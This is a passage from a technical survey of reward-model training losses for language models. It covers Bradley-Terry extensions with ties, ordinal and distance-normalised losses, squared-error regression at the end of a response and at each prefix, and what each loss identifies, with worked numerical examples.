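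The tie model extends Bradley-Terry with a parameter k greater than 1. When two responses have equal scores, the probability of a tie is (k − 1)/(k + 1). *Reward Lightning* (2026), which applies the model to video generation, sets k = 5, so two videos with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of tying. Training on a tie moves the two scores closer together, whereas plain Bradley-Terry often gives tied responses quite different scores. The loss for a win is the margin loss with a fixed margin of log k, which suggests that margins leave some probability for the outcome that neither response clearly wins. The main obstacle is a lack of data, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) notes that its experiments had no human-labelled preferences with ties, which are expensive to collect.

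Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin, scaled and soft-label losses have no underlying account of how people assign strengths. Their alternative divides the number line into intervals, one for each level of preference, and learns the boundaries during training. An annotator's label depends on which interval the score gap falls into after logistic noise is added. With only three levels (win, tie and loss) and symmetric boundaries, this is the tie model with a learned k. They assume that all annotators share the same boundaries. The method needs a penalty on the size of the boundaries, because boundaries and scores could otherwise grow together without limit.

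They compared their main version with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, and with two other versions of their own, across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The main version had the best average in 7 of the 12 settings, a modest advantage. They also report that the mean gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 with the plain loss to 0.50. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the penalty on the boundaries also limits the scale of the scores, and shrinking every score would reduce the gap without correcting any rankings. The number of wrongly ranked pairs, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, fell from 433 to 282. Their model also predicted the strength of preferences it had not seen in training to within one level of the human label 72.5% of the time.

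*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9. The model needs no new output layer, since it reads these from the probabilities that the language model gives to the nine digits as its next token. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn independently for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_s p_A(s) × P(B's rating is below s)

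Suppose response A has probability 0.6 of being rated 8 and 0.4 of being rated 6, while response B is equally likely to be rated 7 or 3. A wins whenever it is rated 8, and half the time when it is rated 6, so its probability of winning is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The loss is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The method uses the mean rating as a single score, which is 7.2 for A and 5 for B. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape. Allowing other shapes lets the model represent a response that some people rate highly and others poorly.

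Comparisons alone still don't give the ratings a fixed meaning. The loss is zero whether the model is certain that the preferred response is a 9 and the other a 1, or certain that they are a 2 and a 1. An optional second stage therefore uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to move ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the rating-based loss beat the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across benchmarks. Adding the quality labels gave mixed results on general data, where an AI had supplied most of the labels, and consistent gains on role-playing data.

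### The distance between two responses

A pair's influence on training depends on both how wrongly the model ranks it and the distance between the vectors for its two responses. The update to the last layer is proportional to (1 − σ(d)) × (e_w − e_l). Xie and colleagues show that the distance also limits the size of updates in the rest of the network, provided that the network's behaviour changes smoothly between similar vectors. They found that updates grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same ranking error.

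Responses with similar vectors tend to produce small updates, which can weaken learning where small differences matter. In one example, two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number differ by a single letter, because one checks whether j is prime and the other checks whether n is. The second program is wrong, but the two vectors are close together. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request, by contrast, have vectors far apart. On RewardBench, pairs in the reasoning category, which covers maths and code, had the smallest distances and produced the smallest updates.

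The distance between e_w and e_l affects the scores more than it affects the update. A change in φ proportional to (e_w − e_l) changes the score gap in proportion to the squared distance. Considering the last layer alone, if one pair is at distance 2 and another at distance 20, an equal ranking error moves the first pair's gap only a hundredth as far as the second's.

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

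w = μ / (‖e_w − e_l‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With an average distance of 10, the pair at distance 2 has its loss multiplied by 5, and the pair at distance 20 has its loss halved. The first gap now moves a tenth as far as the second instead of a hundredth. The calculation costs almost nothing, because the network has already produced both vectors.

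Xie and colleagues trained models of 2 and 3 billion parameters on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. In all four combinations, NormBT raised average accuracy on RewardBench, by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The gains came mostly from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. With five random seeds and half of one dataset, the average gain was 1.46 points (standard error 0.61) and the gain on reasoning was 5.16 (2.13), while safety barely changed. This pattern matches the explanation, since reasoning has the closest pairs and improved most. Without a running average, accuracy fell to 67.8%, well below the accuracy with the plain loss.

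A small distance may reflect a hard but meaningful comparison, or it may mean that the two responses are nearly identical and the annotator chose almost at random. In the second case, NormBT amplifies noise. The researchers acknowledge this risk and note that filtering had removed pairs with identical ratings from their data. In best-of-N selection, models trained with NormBT chose better responses according to a larger reward model, but the researchers did not use the reward models to train a policy.

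### Intransitive preferences

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a more basic objection. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, but human preferences can form a cycle. This can happen even if each person is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

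A Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes minimizes its loss by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, although the true figure is 67%, and its loss is 0.693. A model free to predict each pair separately could reach 0.637. The Bradley-Terry model also imposes a stricter condition than transitivity, because its odds multiply. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, each at odds of 4 to 1, a model that fits both rates must predict odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for A over C.

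*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated process and values it for its simple loss, not as a full account of why preferences vary. This is a reasonable defence against mild departures from the model. If the noise isn't quite logistic, for instance, the scores can still put responses in the right order, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only a correct order to choose good responses. The defence doesn't address true cycles, in which no correct order exists.

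A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whether it is trained with a pairwise ranking loss or squared error. A network that reads both responses together and predicts which one people prefer could represent a cycle, but it would be harder to use. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 calls instead of 16, and if the preferences form a cycle, there may still be no overall winner.

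Ordinary training data also gives little evidence of how common cycles are. Detecting a cycle requires comparisons among the same three responses, but most responses appear in only one pair. When annotators rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, each ranking is necessarily transitive, so a cycle could appear only when combining different annotators' rankings of the same responses.

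## Training on scores with squared error, at the end and at every prefix

Training on scores takes one response at a time. The pointwise squared-error loss for one labelled response is

L = (r − s)²

where r is the model's score and s is the label. Many papers call a model trained this way a regression reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues build theirs almost exactly like a pairwise reward model, so the difference lies in the labels and the loss.

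### What one training step does

The derivative of the loss with respect to r is 2(r − s). If the network scores the first egg answer, response A, at 0.5 and its label is 0.9, the derivative is −0.8. If a program could adjust the score directly with a step size of 0.1, the first step would raise it to 0.58 and the second to 0.644. Each step would close a fifth of the remaining distance, so the steps would shrink toward zero as the score approached 0.9. The Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum for a single pair, because widening the gap between the two scores always lowers it.

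With squared error, the gradient on a score is proportional to the error. On a scale from 0 to 4, if the model correctly predicts 4 for a response mislabeled as 0, the gradient is eight times as large as it would be for a score that is off by half a point. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap between the two responses' scores never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however wrong the label. A short rating scale limits the squared-error gradient, since no label can be more than 4 points from a prediction within the scale.

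In the last layer, the weights φ change by the step size times 2(s − r)e, where e is the response's vector. The pairwise update contains the difference e_w − e_l, so whatever the two responses have in common cancels out. The squared-error update uses e itself, so it also changes the weights on features that both egg answers share, such as those reflecting the question, the language and the style. A regression model therefore has to learn how well responses to a given kind of prompt usually score, as well as which of them are better.

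### When ratings disagree

Suppose several people rate the same response, and the loss is the average of (r − s)² over their ratings. Its derivative is 2(r − s̄), where s̄ is the mean rating, so the best score is the mean. The average loss can also be written as

(r − s̄)² + (variance of the ratings)

On a scale from 1 to 5, a response with ratings of 1 and 5 has an average loss of (r − 3)² + 4 for a score r. A response that two people rated 3 has a loss of (r − 3)². The extra 4 is a constant, so the derivative is the same for both responses. They therefore have the same effect on training, and the finished model's scores don't show that people disagreed about one of them. For the same reason, a developer can average the ratings before training or use them one by one, provided that every response has the same number of ratings.

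Squared error, like the Bradley-Terry loss, can be justified as maximum likelihood. If each rating equals the response's true quality plus normally distributed noise, with the same variance v for every response, the negative log-probability of a rating is (s − r)²/(2v) plus a constant, so minimizing squared error maximizes the likelihood of the ratings. Because this assumes that people disagree equally about every response, the model doesn't learn which responses they disagree about more.

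Wang, Dong and colleagues ran into this limit when one of their methods for training a policy needed a probability for each possible rating. To get these probabilities, they rescaled the single predicted score to a number u between 0 and 1 and used a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on that interval, with parameters 24u and 24(1 − u). They picked 24 because it matched the training data. The standard deviation of this distribution is √(u(1 − u)/25), so a predicted rating of 2 on the 0–4 scale always has a spread of 0.4 points, whether the annotators all chose 2 or split evenly between 1 and 3.

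Taking a mean also assumes that the steps of the scale are equally large. Ratings are ordinal, as Wang, Dong and colleagues point out. A 4 is better than a 3, but not necessarily by as much as a 1 is better than a 0. If annotators reserve 0 for dangerous answers, a response rated 0 and 4 is arguably worse than one rated 2 and 2, yet both have a target of 2.

Since the target is a mean, cleaning the data can change it. If five people rate a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, the HelpSteer2 rule of keeping the three ratings closest to each other leaves 3, 4 and 4, which raises the mean from 2.4 to about 3.7. The network is then trained to score the response as good, although two of the five raters thought it was poor.

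### Several ratings at once

Annotators often rate several qualities of a response, and a regression model can have one output for each. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the loss as the squared distance between a list of predicted scores and a list of labels:

L = Σ_j (r_j − s_j)²

The sum runs over the attributes. Each attribute has its own weights in the last layer and shares the rest of the network with the others. The NVIDIA datasets have five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in the series, each response was rated by one annotator, who had first taken a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.

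The five ratings in HelpSteer2 are partly redundant. Correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so the outputs trained on those two ratings learn nearly the same thing. But verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness.

The attributes also contribute unequally to the loss. The standard deviation is 1.27 for both helpfulness and correctness, and between 0.65 and 0.76 for the other three. If a network always predicted each attribute's mean, its total squared error would be about 4.7, with more than two thirds from helpfulness and correctness. An unweighted sum therefore emphasizes these two, although nobody decided that they matter most. A developer who wants a different balance has to rescale the labels or weight the terms.

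Selecting or training on responses then requires combining the five outputs into one number. Wang, Dong and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence and left out the other two. They picked the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench, so they used comparisons to decide how to combine the ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a model on helpfulness alone, which makes this step unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues put a pairwise output and the attribute outputs on the same network and added the two losses, so the pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

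A squared-error loss has a finite minimum, but the network can still overfit by learning the noise in individual ratings. The HelpSteer2 team trained on its data for two epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out responses.

### A target at every prefix

The regression models above have a target only at the end of the response. Deng and Raffel wanted scores for unfinished text, to steer a language model during generation. Their cumulative squared-error loss compares the output at every prefix with the label of the finished text. For a text of l tokens with label s, it is

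L = Σ_t t × (r_t − s)² / (l(l + 1)/2)

where r_t is the model's score after t tokens and the sum runs from t = 1 to t = l. The divisor is the sum 1 + 2 + … + l, so the weights on the prefixes add up to one. The loss is a weighted mean of the squared errors, and every text has the same total weight whatever its length.

Take a text of three tokens with label 1, for which the model predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9:

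| Tokens read | Prediction | Squared error | Multiplied by t | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.10 |

The products add up to 0.71, and dividing by 6 gives a loss of about 0.118. A loss on the last token alone would be 0.01, and an unweighted mean of the three squared errors would be about 0.177. The last column is the derivative with respect to each prediction, 2t(r_t − s)/6. It is largest in magnitude for the second prediction, because the first has a larger error but only half the weight.

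In longer texts, most of the weight falls on the later prefixes. With 20 tokens, the first prefix has a weight of 1/210 and the last has 20/210, and the prefixes ending in the second half of the text have about 74% of the total. This seems sensible, because it is hard to predict from the first word of a comment how the comment will turn out, so a large error there is often unavoidable.

### What the score of a prefix means

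According to Deng and Raffel, the loss encourages the model to give the correct reward for every prefix. But nobody has labelled the prefixes, and texts with different labels can start with the same prefix, as the two egg answers do with "Boil it for".

To find the best single score for a shared prefix of t tokens, collect all the terms in the training loss that involve it. If n training texts begin with it, and text i has length l_i and label s_i, the terms are

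Σ_i w_i × (r − s_i)², with w_i = 2t / (l_i(l_i + 1))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = Σ_i w_i s_i / Σ_i w_i

The best score for a prefix is a weighted mean of the final labels of the training texts that begin with it. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) derives this for arbitrary weights. If A and B are the only training texts that begin with "Boil it for", and they have the same number of tokens, the score is 0.55.

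The factor t is the same for every text that shares the prefix, so it cancels, and giving more weight to later prefixes doesn't change the best score for any prefix. The weighting matters only when the network can't fit all of these scores, in which case it will tend to be more accurate near the end of a text.

The divisor doesn't cancel, so each text's weight at a shared prefix is proportional to 1/(l(l + 1)). This is 1/110 for a text of 10 tokens and 1/420 for a text of 20, so the shorter text counts about 3.8 times as much. Suppose "Boil it for" begins a 10-token answer with label 0.9 and a 20-token answer with label 0.2. The plain mean is 0.55, but the loss is lowest at a score of about 0.75. With the labels swapped, it is lowest at about 0.35. If length is unrelated to quality, the errors average out over many texts. If short texts tend to have better or worse labels than long ones,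 the scores of early prefixes shift towards the short texts' labels. Dropping the divisor would restore the plain mean, but a 20-token text would then have 3.8 times the total weight of a 10-token text, and long texts would dominate training.

A more serious limitation is that the mean is taken over the training texts, which may not resemble what the language model would write next. Suppose ten training answers of equal length begin with "Boil it for", and nine of them recommend two minutes (label 0.2) while one recommends ten (label 0.9). The loss trains the reward model to score this prefix 0.27. A competent language model might continue with "ten" 90% of the time and "two" otherwise, so the mean label of its answers would be 0.83. Someone using the score to steer this model would want 0.83. The two means would match if the training texts were samples from the language model, but Deng and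 Raffel trained on comments and reviews that people had written.

The formula also assumes that the network can give each prefix its own best score. Most long prefixes occur in only one training text, so the mean is just that text's label. A network that fitted the data perfectly would then give response A a score of 0.9 as soon as the prefix became unique, as if the ending were already settled. In practice, similar prefixes from different texts have similar vectors, and the network cannot easily give them very different scores. It therefore learns something closer to an average over texts with similar openings, and its own representation determines which openings count as similar.

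Troshin and colleagues picture the training data as a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every possible next token. Each cell holds the mean label of the training texts that begin with that prefix and token, and nearly all the cells are empty. During generation, however, the program uses the scores of many tokens that never followed the prefix in training. The loss sets no target for these tokens, so their scores depend on how the network generalizes.

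In their own reward model, Troshin and colleagues split the score into a baseline for the prefix and a change for each next token. They penalized the squared change for tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model then tends to fall back on the baseline when it has no evidence about a token. If all candidates get the baseline score, the language model's probabilities don't change. Removing the penalty made the generated text slightly less fluent, while toxicity fell by a comparable amount.

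Binary cross-entropy also leads to a mean when labels are between 0 and 1. The model's output r goes through a sigmoid, and the loss for a label s is −s log σ(r) − (1 − s) log(1 − σ(r)). With the same weights as squared error, this loss is lowest when σ(r) equals the same weighted mean. On 1,000 prompts, Troshin and colleagues found that squared error gave a slightly better balance between low toxicity and fluency than cross-entropy. Because both losses have the same target, the difference presumably comes from how training approaches it, or from the different scale of the scores during generation.

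### Where the target numbers come from

The most direct source of scores is people who rate whole texts. Deng and Raffel trained their toxicity model on 2 million comments from a dataset released by Jigsaw, a research group within Google. The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". According to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, a searchable version of the data, a comment's label is the fraction of raters who considered it toxic.

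Each label is therefore already a mean, and the reward model learns a mean of these means. A label of 0.5 means that half the raters objected, not that the comment is half as bad as one labeled 1. A mild insult that everyone notices can get 1, while a veiled threat that half the raters miss gets 0.5. Pairwise labels have the same weakness when developers infer the size of a difference from the share of people who noticed it.

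Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on these labels for five passes. Its squared error on a test set was 0.0147, or a typical miss of about 0.12. This is less impressive than it may look because most comments have low labels. In the training data that Troshin and colleagues analysed, always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of 0.046. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the second covers prefixes that occur with at least two different next tokens.

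For sentiment, Deng and Raffel used millions of product and movie reviews, each marked as positive or negative. With labels of 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the weighted mean at a prefix estimates the probability that a review with that opening is positive.

Language models can supply ratings too. Zhang and colleagues used 240,000 responses from UltraFeedback that a GPT model had rated, and about 20,000 from HelpSteer2 that people had rated. They write that human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers and that machine ratings are often of low quality.

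The targets can also come from another reward model. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's scores. Troshin and colleagues distilled the reward models that Deng and Raffel had trained into a faster design, using the squared difference between student and teacher scores at each prefix. The student matched its teacher on toxicity and did slightly better on sentiment. It also did slightly better than a network of the same design trained on the original labels. They suggest that this is because a short prefix occurs in many texts with conflicting labels, which the network has to average, whereas the teacher gives one fixed score for each prefix. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, including any bias towards the labels of short texts.

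Targets can also be computed returns, meaning the total reward from some point to the end. For a robot in a simulator, a program can add up the rewards exactly. For text, a program can have the language model finish a prefix, score the result with a reward model for complete responses, and use that score as the prefix's target. Rashid and colleagues describe a method called controlled decoding that does this. The mean is then over the language model's own continuations rather than a fixed collection of texts.

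Deng and Raffel fitted their 2023 reward models directly to toxicity and sentiment labels, with no teacher model and no preference pairs. IBM's implementation of the method likewise trains the reward model on a dataset of texts and labels. Rashid and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that Deng and Raffel used their loss to distill a reward model trained on full sequences. That description fits the later student models of Troshin and colleagues, but not the 2023 models.

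Ignoring the extra weight on short comments, a score of 0.3 from the 2023 toxicity model is an estimate that about 30% of raters would call the finished comment toxic, for comments with a similar opening. A model distilled from a pairwise reward model would reproduce that model's scores, in which 0.3 has no fixed meaning.

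## What each loss determines and what it leaves free

Pairwise and pointwise reward models usually differ both in whether they train on pairs or single responses and in their loss function. The Bradley-Terry model trains on pairs with a logistic loss, meaning one built from log σ, while the regression model trains on single responses with a squared-error loss. Developers can also apply squared error to pairs, or a logistic loss to single responses, so when a comparison changes both choices, either could explain a difference between the models.

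If people prefer response A to response B, and the two have numerical labels s_A and s_B, the four possible losses for the pair are:

| | Logistic loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | −log σ(r_A − r_B) | ((r_A − r_B) − (s_A − s_B))² |
| Single responses | −log σ(r_A) − log σ(−r_B) | (r_A − s_A)² + (r_B − s_B)² |

The Bradley-Terry loss applies a logistic loss to the difference between two responses' scores, and the pointwise squared-error loss applies squared error to each response's score separately. Squared error on differences requires a number for the gap between responses A and B, which developers can compute from two ratings or ask annotators for directly. The logistic loss on single responses trains a classifier to predict, from each response alone, whether it won or lost its comparison, so the only label it requires is which response won.

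### Adding 3 to every score

Take the egg answers, with labels of 0.9 and 0.2, and a network that scores them at 0.8 and 0.4. Then add 3 to both scores:

| Loss | Scores 0.8 and 0.4 | Scores 3.8 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Squared error on differences | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Classifier on single responses | 1.284 | 3.455 |
| Squared error on single scores | 0.05 | 18.65 |

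Both pairwise losses depend on the scores only through r_A − r_B, which is 0.4 either way. Adding 3 to every score for the egg question and subtracting 5 from every score for a request for a poem would change neither loss on any pair of responses to the same prompt. The other two losses would change, because each compares a response's score with a fixed target.

### What unlimited data would settle

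*Identifiability* is the technical name for this issue. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines it as whether infinite, exhaustive samples from a model would be enough to recover the model's parameters. It is a property of the kind of data, so a cleverer training algorithm can't make up for a lack of it. For reward models, one can ask about the order of the scores, the gaps between them, the scale of those gaps and the offset:

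| Loss | Order within a prompt | Gaps | Scale | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | determined | determined if the noise fits the model | depends on annotators' noise | free for each prompt |
| Squared error on differences | determined | determined | same as the labels | free for each prompt |
| Classifier on single responses | determined if all responses face similar opponents | compressed | log-odds of winning | depends on the opponents |
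| Squared error on single scores | determined | determined | same as the labels | same as the labels |

Squared error on single scores leaves nothing free, since the best score for each response is its mean label.

The free offset in the pairwise losses comes partly from what annotators compare. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical result that the data determine Bradley-Terry scores up to one additive constant if the comparisons form a strongly connected graph. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, no comparison links the egg question to the poem, and each prompt has its own constant. But a neural network shares weights across prompts, so if accuracy raises scores within many prompts, a prompt whose answers are all accurate will probably get high scores too. Those high scores may be sensible, but no term in the loss compares scores across prompts.

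The scale of Bradley-Terry scores comes from assuming that the noise in annotators' choices has a standard spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response, with normally distributed noise. Comparisons can't determine the scale in this model, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The paper fixes both scale and offset with two anchors, each the probability that a response's quality exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 97.7% of people call a response acceptable and 84.1% call it good, its mean is two standard deviations above 0 and one above 1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 2. The anchors require absolute judgments, so annotators can no longer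 be asked only for comparisons.

With unlimited data, the classifier's score becomes the log-odds that a response beats whatever annotators compare it with. If all responses to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, better ones win more often, so the classifier ranks them correctly, but its scores are closer together than the true rewards. For example, if opponents are equally likely to have a true reward of 0 or 4, a response with reward 4 wins 74.1% of the time and one with reward 0 wins 25.9%. The classifier scores them at 1.05 and −1.05, a gap of 2.1 instead of 4. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound of r − C on the log-odds of winning, where r is the response's true reward and C is the same for every response.

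The classifier can also put responses in the wrong order if they are compared with different opponents. A response with reward 3 that is compared only with other responses of reward 3 wins half the time, while a response with reward 1 that is compared only with responses of reward 0 wins 73% of the time and gets the higher score. The classifier's scores have no free offset, but the offset it learns depends little on quality, because when comparisons stay within a prompt, the average win rate is one half for every prompt, whether its responses are all excellent or all bad.

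### When a Bradley-Terry gap means something

Bradley-Terry gaps come from disagreement among annotators, so they could not be learned if annotators always chose the better response. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the more general point that, when behaviours are compared in reinforcement learning, noiseless choices give information only about the order of rewards, while noisy choices of the Bradley-Terry type also give information about their size.

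The noise in people's judgments also has to fit the model, with the same spread everywhere. Suppose judgments of poems are twice as noisy as judgments of recipes. If 80% of people prefer the better of two recipes, only 67% will prefer the better of two poems that differ in quality by the same amount. The Bradley-Terry gap is then 1.39 for the recipes and 0.69 for the poems.

Even with the right kind of noise, large gaps are hard to estimate. In Sun and colleagues' theory, the error in a gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability p divided by p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. They conclude that annotators should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

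To measure how much a difference matters, and not just how obvious it is, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and train with squared error on differences:

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

Here w is the stated payment for moving from y to y′. The offset stays free, but a gap of 5 now means the same on every prompt, provided that a given payment does too. The researchers collected stated payments from five annotators for each of more than 25,000 pairs and divided each annotator's figures by their standard deviation. Annotators reported that stating a payment took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner.

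On held-out pairs, the squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower after training on payments than after training on choices with a Bradley-Terry loss, which shows that the payments contain a learnable signal. It is weaker evidence that Bradley-Terry gaps are wrong, because only one model was trained to predict payments. The other produced log-odds, so part of the difference may come from the units. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model fails because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. But the model assumes logistic noise in judging a given pair. Payments pooled over thousands of pairs also reflect real differences between the pairs, so they needn't be logistic even if the model is right.

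### The argument that order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need correct gaps at all. Their criterion, order consistency, requires that for any two responses the learned scores r̂ fall in the same order as the true rewards r:

(r̂₁ − r̂₂) × (r₁ − r₂) > 0

Any strictly increasing function of the true reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Developers can't observe the true rewards, so they train for agreement with annotators instead. The argument for this assumes only that annotators are right more often when the gap between the true rewards is larger. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this assumption, as do many other models.

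One theorem guarantees that a model which agrees closely enough with the annotations will mostly put responses in the correct order, but the guarantee is of little use for ordinary data. With one choice of the theorem's constants, a model that agrees with 99.5% of labels is guaranteed to order at least 70% of pairs correctly, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are right less than about 97% of the time. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, no model can agree with 99.5% of new labels.

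The classifier on single responses follows from the same idea. If it correctly predicts that A wins and that B loses, it orders the pair correctly. The chance of misordering the pair is therefore at most the sum of the chances of misclassifying each response, and training can reduce these separately. This approach also lets developers use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

The team ran more than 12,000 experiments, crossing six language models, two datasets (prompts about helpfulness and about harmlessness), three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, three reward models, four amounts of data and five random seeds. The language models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The team used existing "golden" reward models as annotators and sampled labels so that the better response was chosen with probability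 σ(c × score gap). Raising c from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. The reward models under test took fixed vectors from Gemma 2B as input. They were a small network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network trained as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees. Each picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the golden reward model scored its picks.

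The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model. At the default noise level, they outperformed it with every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and their performance fell less as more labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Its worse results elsewhere can't be due to a wrong assumption about noise, because the simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The results show that the correct statistical model isn't always the best choice with limited, noisy data, at least for small networks on fixed vectors.

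The same experiments tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend. These comparisons improved the chosen responses, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. In one test, the team scored ten responses per prompt and paired the two in the middle. Training on those pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, whereas comparing across prompts worked well. When they paired the best with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. Random pairs had average quality gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common. But the golden reward model compares across prompts by subtracting two scores, so the experiments don't measure how much noise human annotators would add.

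### Uses that depend on the gaps

Best-of-500 selection depends only on the order of scores within a prompt, so the experiments tested the argument in the one setting where it has to hold. When a method averages scores or adds them to other quantities, as RLHF and reward-guided decoding do, the order of the scores alone doesn't determine the result.

The ranking of answers doesn't always determine which policy has the higher mean reward. Suppose one policy always gives a middling answer and another gives the best and worst answers equally often. If the worst, middling and best answers have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, the second policy has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.4. If the middling answer's reward is 0.6 instead, the first policy has the higher mean, even though the answers are still ranked in the same order.

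Whitfill and Slocum point out that training may not produce a policy that always gives the best answer. It changes one network for all prompts and must keep it near the reference model, so improving some answers can make others worse. They followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began. In their illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another makes two small improvements in style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. They prove that no algorithm given only the winners of comparisons can pick the best available model in every such case. If people value money linearly and there are payments for every possible pair, fitting the differences with squared error and then maximizing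 the mean reward always picks the best available model.

Gaps also affect how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the reward over the policy's responses. This variance equals half the mean squared gap between two responses drawn from the policy. If a reward model shrank the gap between two equally likely egg answers from 0.7 to 0.007, the variance would fall by a factor of 10,000 and the minimum time would rise by a factor of about 22. Rescaling all the scores would undo a uniform shrinkage, but it would not help a reward model that separates rare responses well and likely ones badly.

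They also prove, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, that a reward model that orders every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while one that orders almost every pair incorrectly improves it faster. The second model's accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, which it reaches if it correctly ranks one response above all the others and gets every remaining pair wrong. The case is extreme, but it shows that even perfect order consistency is not enough for reinforcement learning.

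### The same numbers, with and without differencing

If a dataset already contains a score for every response, is it better to fit the scores or the differences between them? Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this for squared error, which isolates the effect of pairing from that of the logistic function. They assume that the true reward has two parts:

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x)

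The learner chooses from a set of candidate functions that includes f*. The other part, b*, can be any function of the prompt. It could reflect a strict annotator who scored every response to one prompt, or a question so hard that every answer gets a low mark.

The data consist of n prompts with m scored responses each. Pointwise regression picks the candidate f that minimizes the mean of

(f(x_i, y_ij) − s_ij)²

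over all responses, where s_ij is the score of response j to prompt i. Difference regression minimizes the mean of

((f(x_i, y_ij) − f(x_i, y_ik)) − (s_ij − s_ik))²

over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. Computing this doesn't require going through every pair. For each prompt, one can take the errors f − s, subtract their mean, and square what remains. Difference regression is thus pointwise regression in which every prompt gets its own free offset.

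Lee and colleagues measure error after subtracting each prompt's mean from both the predictions and the true rewards, so a wrong offset costs nothing. For a finite set of K candidates, the error is at most, apart from constant factors on the statistical terms,

pointwise: 2ε + ((F² + F × R)/n + v/(nm)) × log(K/δ)

differences: (F²/n + (v + F × R)/(nm)) × log(K/δ)

Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. F is the largest value any candidate can take, R is the largest possible score, v is the variance of the noise in the scores, and ε is the mean squared error of the candidate that best fits the full reward, including b*.

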